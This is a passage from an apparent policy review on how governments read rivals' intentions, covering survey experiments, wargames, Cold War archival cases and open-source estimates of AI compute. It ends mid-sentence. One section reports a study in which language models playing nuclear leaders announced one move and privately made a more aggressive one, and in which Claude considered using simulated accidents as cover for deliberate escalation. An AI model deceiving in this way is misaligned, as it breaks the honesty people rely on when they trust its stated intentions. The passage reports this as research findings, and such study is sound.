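CSET applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI policies that are mostly meant to reassure, but Quek's respondents judged only a threat of war. Experiments on reassurance suggest that people are less likely to believe a reassurance than a threat backed by the same effort.

*Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents believed a state was being aggressive when it mobilized a small proportion of its army, but did not believe it was being conciliatory when it removed even a large proportion. The study calls this a negativity bias. It could also be sound reasoning, because a peaceful state seldom mobilizes, while a hostile one can withdraw its troops and send them back later. Either explanation implies that a state will find it hard to reassure others. If people judge AI programs in the same way, a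 small new unit of attack drones could outweigh the cancellation of a much larger program.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2020) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals most changed the minds of people who needed reassurance least, so they widened the divide in opinion. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun attribute this to motivated skepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and find reasons to dismiss the rest.

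Opinions can also diverge when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose one official puts the chance that a rival is benign at 60% and another puts it at 20%, and the rival then accepts inspections of its data centers. The first official thinks a benign state is four times as likely as a hostile one to accept, and raises the estimate to 86%. The second thinks a hostile state would accept just as readily and fool the inspectors, so the estimate stays at 20%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, yet the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 66. Any motivated reasoning would be in how the second official came to believe that inspectors are easy to fool. A sender might persuade skeptics more effectively by asking them beforehand what they think a hostile state would refuse.

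Other experiments test whether anyone punishes a state for breaking a promise of peace. Yoder, mentioned earlier, reported that domestic audiences do so weakly if at all. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) studied foreign audiences by asking 1,515 American adults about a hypothetical military buildup by China or Japan that violated a commitment to peace. The violation made respondents less willing to believe the state's future commitments, especially when the state was China, a rival of the United States. They still wanted to cooperate with it on matters of shared concern.

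Takei concludes that reputation can, with some limitations, make assurances credible. This offers some hope for public AI pledges, but a state that loses its credibility and keeps its trade and joint projects has not lost very much. The milder reaction to Japan, an American ally, may also matter. If people elsewhere are similarly lenient toward their own allies, the most forgiving response to a broken American promise about AI would come from America's friends, which are among the countries best placed to punish it.

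*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* points out that a state will give in to a threat only if it believes the other side will then leave it alone. The paper argues that this belief depends on the threatening state's power and its reputation for restraint. An experiment that measures only whether people expect punishment for defiance therefore leaves out whether they expect to be left alone if they comply, which also affects whether coercion works.

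### Threats that a computer would carry out

The most direct experiments on AI and signaling concern the idea that a nuclear threat is more believable if a computer would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on 800 British adults in September 2023. Respondents first read a scenario in which Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This warning doesn't mention nuclear weapons. After answering questions about it, respondents read one of two other versions, in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignores the warning. In one version Putin would make the final decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

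The explicit threats changed respondents' beliefs more than their support for military action. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line was 35% after the vague warning and 56% after the explicit threats. Support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54% to 45%. Many respondents evidently believed the threats but were prepared to defy them.

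Automation added to both effects. On average, respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would. With a computer deciding, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11% with Putin deciding. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the higher perceived chance of nuclear use accounted for over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line, so other factors may also have contributed.

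The wording of that first study favored automation, because respondents read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, though a real system might well have an override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the phrase for a second study, of about 1,060 British adults, and a third, of 117 members of the UK Parliament. They call the evidence for automation across the three studies somewhat inconsistent. The advantage of an explicit threat over a vague one is better established.

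In every version with an explicit threat, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they had also confirmed that the system was switched on. The results therefore describe how people might react to an automated threat once they accept that the automation is real. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effect of doubt to later research.

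The threats also had drawbacks for the state making them. As the spiral model predicts, after an explicit nuclear threat the British public saw Russia as more dangerous, wanted to spend significantly more on defense and was less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. The public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of Parliament did not. Fear of an accident could help a state frighten its enemy into backing down. If politicians don't share that fear, they may be too relaxed about a danger that exists whoever the threat is aimed at.

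### When AI takes part in a crisis

AI can affect how governments judge each other's intentions even when nobody uses it to make a threat. When a rival's ship fires on a patrol boat, observers ask who gave the order and why, but if the ship is autonomous, there may have been no order. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, used two survey experiments to see how American national security experts would respond to the use of AI in a crisis. The experts' decisions changed in response to AI use by both friendly and rival forces. Leaders may therefore draw different conclusions from the same act depending on whether they think a person or an algorithm was responsible. A state that wants others to interpret its conduct correctly would need to convince them which it was.

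Wargames let researchers watch such judgments develop over several moves. In Wong, Yurchak and colleagues' RAND study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players signaled resolve and commitment by changing how much autonomy they gave their weapons. The players came up with this signal themselves, and Schwartz and Horowitz later tested it. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

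The game gave mixed support to Sterbenz and Trager's argument that machines are worse than soldiers at showing commitment. Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that allies may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. They point out that deterrence used to depend on people understanding people, but now also requires people to understand machines and machines to understand people. They expect machines to be poor at recognizing human signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. These findings come from a single wargame, which can reveal an overlooked danger but cannot show how often it would occur. Wong and colleagues recommend playing through more scenarios.

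CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tried to turn a wargame into a proper experiment. In early 2023, 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, played Green State in a crisis with its nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, over a small ally of Green's. The organizers had secretly scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis would get steadily worse. They randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that they told only one group how advanced Purple's AI was.

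In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but 29 players are too few to support that conclusion. If the groups had 15 and 14 members, and 9 of the 15 and 13 of the 14 chose the same option, the difference would still not be significant by the usual standard. The game varied what players knew about a rival's AI, but it had no version of the crisis without AI for comparison.

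The players' discussions are more informative about signaling. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region. Some players who knew about Purple's AI worried that its automated warning systems might be unable to distinguish a show of resolve from preparation for an attack. The other group put more effort into diplomacy to clarify what Purple's AI could do and how Purple was using it. They thought the crisis would be more stable if each side understood the other's systems. Some also noticed that using extra surveillance to collect this information might undermine their attempts to calm the crisis.

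### Language models as rival leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human players with three large language models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises that lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal, which announced what it would do, and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. On every turn, Payne could compare what a leader announced with what it had privately decided, a comparison historians can rarely make.

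The models' signals matched their actions about 70% of the time overall, with Claude and GPT-5.2 at 72 to 75% and Gemini at 50%. Claude's reliability depended on how far it was escalating. The table uses Payne's scale, which puts the first actual use of nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
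|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Some of Claude's written reasoning fits this interpretation. But part of the pattern would appear even without a strategy, because an action near the top of the scale can exceed its signal by a lot but fall short of it by only a little. The other models made little use of the pattern, although it was visible in their records of Claude's earlier moves. At one point GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of overshooting to poor self-control and did not consider that it might be intentional. Quek's receivers had similarly failed to see what senders meant.

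Deadlines changed how the models played. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other two models, which learned to expect restraint from it. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games. In one of these, it signaled a fairly serious escalation on the second-to-last turn but did something much milder. On the last turn, it announced and chose a large nuclear campaign, which one of the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out war. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through. Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, but allows that this may not have been intentional. Since its last announcement was accurate, the deadline seems a better explanation than deceit. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed.

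In Payne's games, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was informed that this was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. In some of them, Claude noted that its opponent might take an accident for part of a plan, and considered using the misunderstanding as cover for a deliberate escalation. In the model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, private misreadings of this kind can trap two peaceful states in conflict. Payne's games raise the further possibility that a state might prefer not to correct such a misreading.

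Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 moves at the nuclear level, though that figure would be more useful if compared with how often they de-escalated when nobody had made a nuclear move. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The games always produced a winner and a loser, which may have made concessions look pointless. Because both sides chose a signal and an action together each turn, neither could respond to an announcement before the move itself. The signals could build or ruin a reputation, but they could not give timely warning, which is much of what governments want from them.

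These games are not a reliable forecast of how human leaders would behave. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and were easily swayed by how the scenario was presented. Payne's results are more useful as a warning about AI advisers, although newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested. A government that relied on such a system to interpret a rival might get a well-argued assessment followed by a forecast inconsistent with it. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only another threat, and the game ended in nuclear war that turn.

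### Promises about AI remain untested

None of these experiments asked people to judge a government's promise about AI. The closest ones tested threats backed by AI and promises about armies and nuclear programs. People may well judge an AI pledge differently, because they can picture a withdrawn army division more easily than a training run that never happened.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could show officials a rival's pledge, for example not to use AI to attack nuclear command systems. Some officials would see the pledge alone, others with a penalty for breaking it, and others with access for inspectors. Researchers should ask officials both what they think of the rival's aims and what they would advise their own government to do, because the British experiments show that the first answer can change much more than the second. They should also include a version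 with no pledge, which Quek's design lacked.

Finding enough officials would be harder. If their answers varied as much as those of Quek's respondents, reliably detecting a half-point difference on the seven-point scale would require about 230 people for each version, and the Knesset has only 120 seats. Researchers need fewer people if they show each person several versions, as Schwartz and Horowitz did with members of Parliament, but people who see the versions side by side may notice a difference that they would miss during a crisis.

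Even a good sample of officials would be judging an unfamiliar rival from a page of text. In their jobs, officials have years of dealings with a rival, colleagues who disagree with them, and intelligence reports that may be wrong. They also know that their country will suffer if they misjudge. Some of these conditions might make them consider more carefully what a deceiver would lose by sending a signal, and others might make them rely on what they already believed.

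## Historical records: how governments have judged rivals' intentions

Declassified memos, intelligence estimates and private letters show how officials judged rivals. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out what leaders and intelligence services treated as evidence of an adversary's long-term intentions.

### What leaders notice and what analysts count

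Yarhi-Milo studied British judgments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's judgments of the Soviet Union in 1977–80, and those of the second Reagan administration in 1985–88. The study compares three explanations. Under the capabilities thesis, observers infer intentions from changes in a rival's armed forces. Under the behavior thesis, they rely on other costly actions, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing an arms control treaty. Yarhi-Milo's own selective attention thesis predicts that the evidence people use depends on their position. Leaders trust information that is vivid or fits their existing theories, even if it cost the rival nothing, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, which is usually weapons. (*US Decision Makers’ Perceptions of Soviet Intentions*, a chapter of Yarhi-Milo's 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary*, adds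 a fourth possibility, that observers look to military doctrine.)

To choose among the theses, Yarhi-Milo checked whether judgments changed when each kind of evidence changed, and whether officials cited that evidence to explain their views. The selective attention thesis fitted best. In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain met Hitler and wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon". Some of Chamberlain's cabinet colleagues thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain gave up hope only in March 1939, when Germany invaded Czechoslovakia and broke assurances that Hitler had given him in person.

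President Carter reacted similarly to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and thought they had reached an understanding. He took Brezhnev's excuse as an insult to his intelligence, and said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else had in office. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had already decided that the Soviet Union was expansionist, largely because of its interventions in Africa. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was mainly defensive and continued to see the Soviet Union as opportunistic. Few signals require a state to sacrifice more than an invasion does, yet of the three men, only Carter changed his mind.

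None of the three based his judgment on the Soviet military buildup. In February 1978 Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant, and it didn't mention military capabilities at all. American intelligence agencies did the reverse. Those that thought the Soviet Union was strong and confident predicted an aggressive foreign policy, and those that thought it weaker predicted a more moderate one. Britain's Chiefs of Staff had also judged the risk of war by counting German forces, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. (The British evidence is less clear-cut, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job.)

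Analysts and leaders differ partly because they have different information. Armed forces live in known garrisons and have to train, so analysts can count them year after year and give ministers figures that look scientific. Analysts have no comparable method for estimating intentions, so they use the expertise they have. Leaders meet their rivals and tend to trust their own ability to read people. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled that he had to allow that Carter might understand Brezhnev better, since Carter had met Brezhnev and Turner never had.

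Each approach has a typical failure. A leader can be charmed, as Chamberlain was. Analysts can reason in a circle. Yarhi-Milo found that American analysts sometimes based forecasts of Soviet forces on assumptions about Soviet intentions, then used those forecasts as evidence of Soviet intentions.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. Until then, American analysts had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In December 1957 they forecast 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history written for the CIA, puts the actual number in 1961 at four.

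Analysts had too little information and filled the gaps with assumptions about what Moscow wanted. For instance, there was a long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958–59. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the engineers had run into problems. The Air Force, which believed that Soviet leaders were seeking decisive superiority, thought the Soviets had a working missile and were already deploying it. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that, a year earlier, the Army and Navy had forecast 50 missiles for mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200.

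An essay released by the CIA (1975) attributes the dispute to a major information gap, which spies, intercepted communications and photography closed in late 1961. That September, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, although the Air Force still believed there were about 50. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the new estimate and also describes a determined Soviet propaganda effort to create an image of great ICBM strength. Moscow was bluffing about its capability, and could do so easily because nobody could yet check its claims.

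Analysts kept making errors after photographs improved. By 1963 they could count existing launchers accurately, but they had to guess how many more the Soviet Union would build. Having overestimated Soviet ambitions in the 1950s, they now assumed Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Garthoff's figures show the resulting errors.

| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
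|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500 to 1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |

The missile gap, usually remembered as a mistake about capability, was also a mistake about intentions. American forecasts of Soviet missile forces depended on judging what Moscow intended, and when that judgment was wrong, the forecasts were too high or too low. Garthoff adds that analysts almost never considered that Soviet programs might be responses to American ones. The United States had already chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs, which gave Moscow a reason to want more than a minimal deterrent.

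### Team B, 1976

The low forecasts of the 1960s convinced some critics that the official estimates were complacent. In 1976 members of a presidential advisory board persuaded George Bush, then director of central intelligence, to let outsiders produce a rival assessment. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, three outside groups examined the same data as the government's analysts. The best known, led by Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. The CIA's draft memorandum *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* explains that the purpose was to determine whether the data could reasonably support a more threatening view, which is much easier to show than that such a view was the most likely one.

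In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and might soon use it to challenge vital Western interests directly. Team B interpreted Soviet weapons in light of that conclusion. For example, American intelligence had found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and Team B treated the lack of evidence as ominous.

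This breaks the rules of probability. If finding evidence of a program would make it more likely that the program exists, then not finding any must make it less likely. Suppose the chance that the program exists is 50%, and that analysts would find evidence of a real program 60% of the time. If they look and find nothing, the chance becomes

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%

The program could still exist, but the failed search is mildly reassuring.

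Garthoff argues that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had only 235. The mobile missile defense system that Team B predicted never appeared. Team B also saw a relentless buildup at a time when Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. It argued that Soviet forces exceeded what mutual deterrence required, but in 1980 the United States had about 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. Judged by the size of its arsenal, the United States would have looked aggressive too, so analysts should apply this test to their own side before using it to judge a rival.

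Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks like one's own government. The complaint had some merit. Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who may be inclined to side with the agency, acknowledges that American estimators repeatedly underestimated the forces Moscow built for Europe and Asia because they regarded those regions as peripheral. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that Team B's panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion, but that the official estimates still needed improvement. Those estimates overstated the pace of Soviet strategic modernization every year from 1974 to 1986, so Team B pushed them further in the wrong direction.

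In late 1980 the heads of American military intelligence wrote that Soviet leaders were confident that the strategic balance had shifted in their favor. A few months later, Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for a surprise nuclear attack by NATO. Each side had mistaken the other's fear for confidence, much as the spiral model predicts.

### A treaty that one side broke from the start

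Governments can also be too trusting. In November 1969 the United States announced it was ending its offensive biological weapons program, and in 1971–72 it destroyed its stockpiles. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. States signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

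Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons program at the end of 1971. The program grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Its reserve factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

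Because the treaty had no inspections, the Soviet signature was cheap talk and not an index of Soviet intentions.

Moscow may also have doubted that the Americans were complying. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception campaign to mislead Soviet scientists about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, although the United States had given up weapons to show restraint, the campaign used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret offensive program was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

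Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the deception did not cause Moscow's decision to violate the treaty. But the Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that his own book with Raymond Zilinskas finds some effect, since Moscow seems to have stepped up its output of one anthrax weapon in the mistaken belief that the United States was doing so too. Both may be true, because the false belief could have affected how much of one weapon the Soviet Union made without being the reason it had a program. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained can't settle the matter. They never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, at least 15 years after the decision to expand.

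The United States had no offensive program between 1971 and 1992, so Soviet intelligence never found one. A state may get little credit for giving up a weapon that its rival could not see.

### Reading Gorbachev, 1987–88

American leaders judged Mikhail Gorbachev's intentions better. In 1987 he accepted the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States. In February 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and that year he also proposed competitive elections, term limits and an independent judiciary. In December he announced large unilateral cuts to Soviet conventional forces in Eastern Europe. In Yarhi-Milo's account, these actions persuaded some Americans and not others.

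| Observer | Main evidence used | Judgment of Soviet intentions |
|---|---|---|
| President Reagan | INF Treaty, withdrawal from Afghanistan, political reforms, four summits with Gorbachev | Much more benign by mid-1988 |
| George Shultz, secretary of state | The same policy changes, and trust in the Soviet foreign minister | Much more benign by mid-1988 |
| Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defense until 1987 | Gorbachev's commitment to communism | Never changed |
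| Intelligence agencies | Soviet military modernization and economic weakness | No revision until mid-1989 |

The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan mattered to Reagan and Shultz because it broke with the Soviet practice of never giving up a communist government. Mark Haas, a political scientist whom Yarhi-Milo quotes, argues that most American leaders also needed to see proposals for democratic institutions before they believed that Gorbachev's liberalism was genuine. Reagan had said in May 1988 that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era, so the military cuts announced that December cannot explain his change of mind. The CIA did not foresee those cuts, and American assessments of the military balance changed only in late 1989, after the Soviet Union had begun to carry them out. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, the intelligence agencies were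 still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

Reagan relied on personal impressions as heavily as Chamberlain had, but he also used a better test. From 1987 he named actions that would show a change in Soviet intentions, such as leaving Afghanistan and releasing dissidents, and watched whether Gorbachev took them. Gorbachev impressed Reagan by quietly giving exit permits to people on lists Reagan had handed him. This required little sacrifice, so a dishonest leader could have done it too, but such a leader would have been much less likely to give up Afghanistan as well.

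Western leaders were right that Gorbachev wanted to end the confrontation with the West, but they could not rely on his word about every weapon. According to Leitenberg, Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the illegal Soviet biological weapons program, and he repeatedly denied its existence to President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and the American secretary of state. Western leaders raised the subject as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without result.

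### Can great powers know each other's intentions?

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that great powers will keep competing because neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior reliably reveals its intentions. Rosato's 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, tests this argument on periods that other scholars describe as trusting, including relations between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the end of the Cold War. Rosato argues that even then, the states remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security as a result.

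The four scholars who published replies had each studied why states might be able to learn about each other. Charles Glaser had argued that a military buildup can change a rival's beliefs about a state's motives. In Andrew Kydd's models, described earlier, a trustworthy state can prove itself by taking risks that an untrustworthy one would avoid. Haas had studied how Gorbachev's domestic reforms changed American minds, and John Owen had argued that liberal democracies tend to trust governments they regard as liberal.

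Much of the dispute is about how confident a government needs to be. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is benign, and then sees several separate actions, each four times as likely from a benign rival as from a hostile one. One such action raises the estimate to 63%, two to 87% and four to 99%, but no number of them raises it to 100%. In the arms race game described earlier, a state needed 67% confidence to hold back, so two actions would be enough. Even four might not be enough for a state that would be destroyed if it wrongly trusted its rival.

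The calculation also assumes that the actions are independent. If a single deceptive plan could produce all of them, the later ones add little evidence. Weinberger and the intelligence agencies reasoned roughly this way about Gorbachev, treating his concessions as parts of one plan to win time or advantage.

The archives support Rosato's claim that doubt about rivals' intentions persists. Reagan wrote that in the spring of 1987 the administration still faced "a lot of uncertainty regarding the Soviets". But he signed the INF Treaty that December despite this uncertainty. A government needs only meaningfully better odds that its rival's intentions are benign to enter a limited agreement that it can later extend or abandon.

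Rosato's case is stronger when a mistake would be irreversible or when the question is about the distant future. Even someone who understood Gorbachev's intentions perfectly could not have known that in 2012 Vladimir Putin would list "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop, a statement Leitenberg calls extremely troubling. Both conditions would apply to a rival's bid for dominance through AI.

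### What the archives can show about AI

Archives are good evidence of how officials reason, because they include private arguments officials made before they knew the outcome. They are much weaker evidence of how often governments misjudge each other, because historians tend to study wars, scandals and dramatic reversals rather than years when two governments correctly judged that nothing was about to happen. A sample of three errors and one success therefore doesn't show that governments are wrong three times out of four.

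Yarhi-Milo studied only Western democracies judging undemocratic rivals, because the records of undemocratic states did not show well enough how their officials reasoned. That leaves a large gap for AI, where Beijing's judgments of Washington matter as much as Washington's of Beijing. Yarhi-Milo also chose not to ask whether observers were right, since this would require knowing what Hitler or the Soviet leaders intended at the time.

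Tracking missiles is a poor guide to tracking AI software. In 1961 American analysts knew what to look for, because launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the Soviet test ranges. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Satellites can also photograph data centers easily, but they cannot detect a model being copied or moved.

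Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI, since much of the work took place in laboratories that could have had a civilian purpose. The belief in a missile gap lasted about four years, until new intelligence ended it. The United States and Britain did not formally ask Moscow to end its biological weapons program until March 1990, more than 18 years after the program began expanding and five months after the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected.

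If intelligence services behave as they did in Yarhi-Milo's cases, they will infer a rival's intentions mainly from the parts of AI they can count, such as chips and power supplies. Leaders will probably put more weight on what their counterparts tell them in person. An adviser could reduce the risk of misjudgment in both groups by asking each, before new evidence arrives, what it would expect to see if its current view of the rival were wrong.

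## Open sources: reading a rival's AI capabilities and AI aims

People who study AI in the United States and China can learn a good deal from public material, whereas the analysts who counted Soviet launchers depended mostly on secret photographs. Companies release models and advertise data centers, and both governments publish plans and speeches. Analysts can estimate a country's capability mostly by testing the models and counting the data centers, and judge its aims mostly by reading the plans and speeches.

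### Counting chips and power

Estimates of AI capability usually start with a count of chips, but a count alone can miss much of the growth in computing power because some chips are far more powerful than others. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. The total computing power of those shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit).

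Analysts can use a site's electricity supply to check its computing power, because a large site cannot easily hide its grid connection or cooling equipment. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site can run about 71,000 chips. Analysts also need to know which chips are inside, because if each chip does half as much computing as they assumed, their estimate of the site's computing power will be double the true figure. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses the company's own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI puts its capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

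That figure compares only two sites, so it is weak evidence of the two countries' totals. Even a good national total wouldn't show who uses the chips or for what. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest is used for other work, such as running ordinary commercial services, but its owners could switch some of it to training.

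What analysts count can also determine which country looks stronger. Chip counts favor the United States. In China, the commentator Zhou Li (周, 2026) reports in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* a common industry view that the main limit on AI growth has moved from chips to electricity. If so, a count of power stations may be more relevant, and it favors China. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article in the Communist Party journal Hongqi Wengao (红旗文稿), makes this argument and points to China's electricity industry, the largest in the world.

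Talent and procurement are harder to count. The same article concedes that foreigners still control China's supply of high-end training chips and that its basic research workforce urgently needs to grow. Admissions are usually more believable than boasts, although a writer who wants more money for research also has a reason to stress shortages. Procurement notices show what armed forces want to buy, but they leave out secret purchases and do not show whether the product works. A published sum may also be a limit rather than actual spending, as with the $200 million ceiling on the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts.

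### Estimating training compute

Analysts also estimate how much computing a developer used to train a model, which used to be a decent guide to what the model could do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that when officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, took up 90 to 99% of training compute. More pretraining compute reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also gain a lot from later training and from data that other models generate, and official counts often leave out the compute used for these.

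Outsiders have also misjudged how much computation goes into training AI models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. About 30,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. Those chips have 1.5% of the computing power that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter, so a foreign government could count nearly every chip in the United States and still not notice such a run.

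Kaplan's disclosure alarmed some people who want governments to monitor AI by monitoring chips. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for most proposed international agreements that depend on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the very strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. Nesov is right about the wording. But the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心), in its report on the essay, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), points out that laws in California and New York count a model as frontier only above 10²⁶ operations. That threshold misses most of a leading company's models, so it is not much use for identifying the leaders.

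The error also affects how Americans judge China. If strong models need less computing than outsiders thought, a country with fewer chips may be closer behind than its chip count suggests. But American companies may owe their efficiency to methods that Chinese companies lack, in which case chip counts would understate the American lead. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments use a great deal of it. National totals therefore remain worth estimating, even though they are a poor guide to any one model.

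### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for considerably less than American companies were spending on frontier models. DeepSeek credited much of the saving to better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, which suggested that American intelligence agencies had not warned them of what DeepSeek had achieved.

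AI Frontiers concludes that analysts should track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data as closely as they track chips and data centers. This is sensible but difficult, because a better algorithm doesn't show up in satellite images and may exist only in a few researchers' heads and files until the company publishes it.

Opinion then shifted quickly. According to the German broadcaster DW, China went from being up to five years behind the United States to just a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye". Some of that change reflected Chinese progress, but its speed probably also means that the earlier estimates were poor. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first evaluated DeepSeek's models, it found them still behind American ones in performance, cost and security.

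### Testing the models

Tests measure what a model can do, so analysts don't have to guess it from chips and money. But results from different tests are hard to combine. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks become too easy within months or years. They therefore built a statistical scale that can compare models even if the models took different tests.

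CAISI uses a similar method, which comes from the design of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

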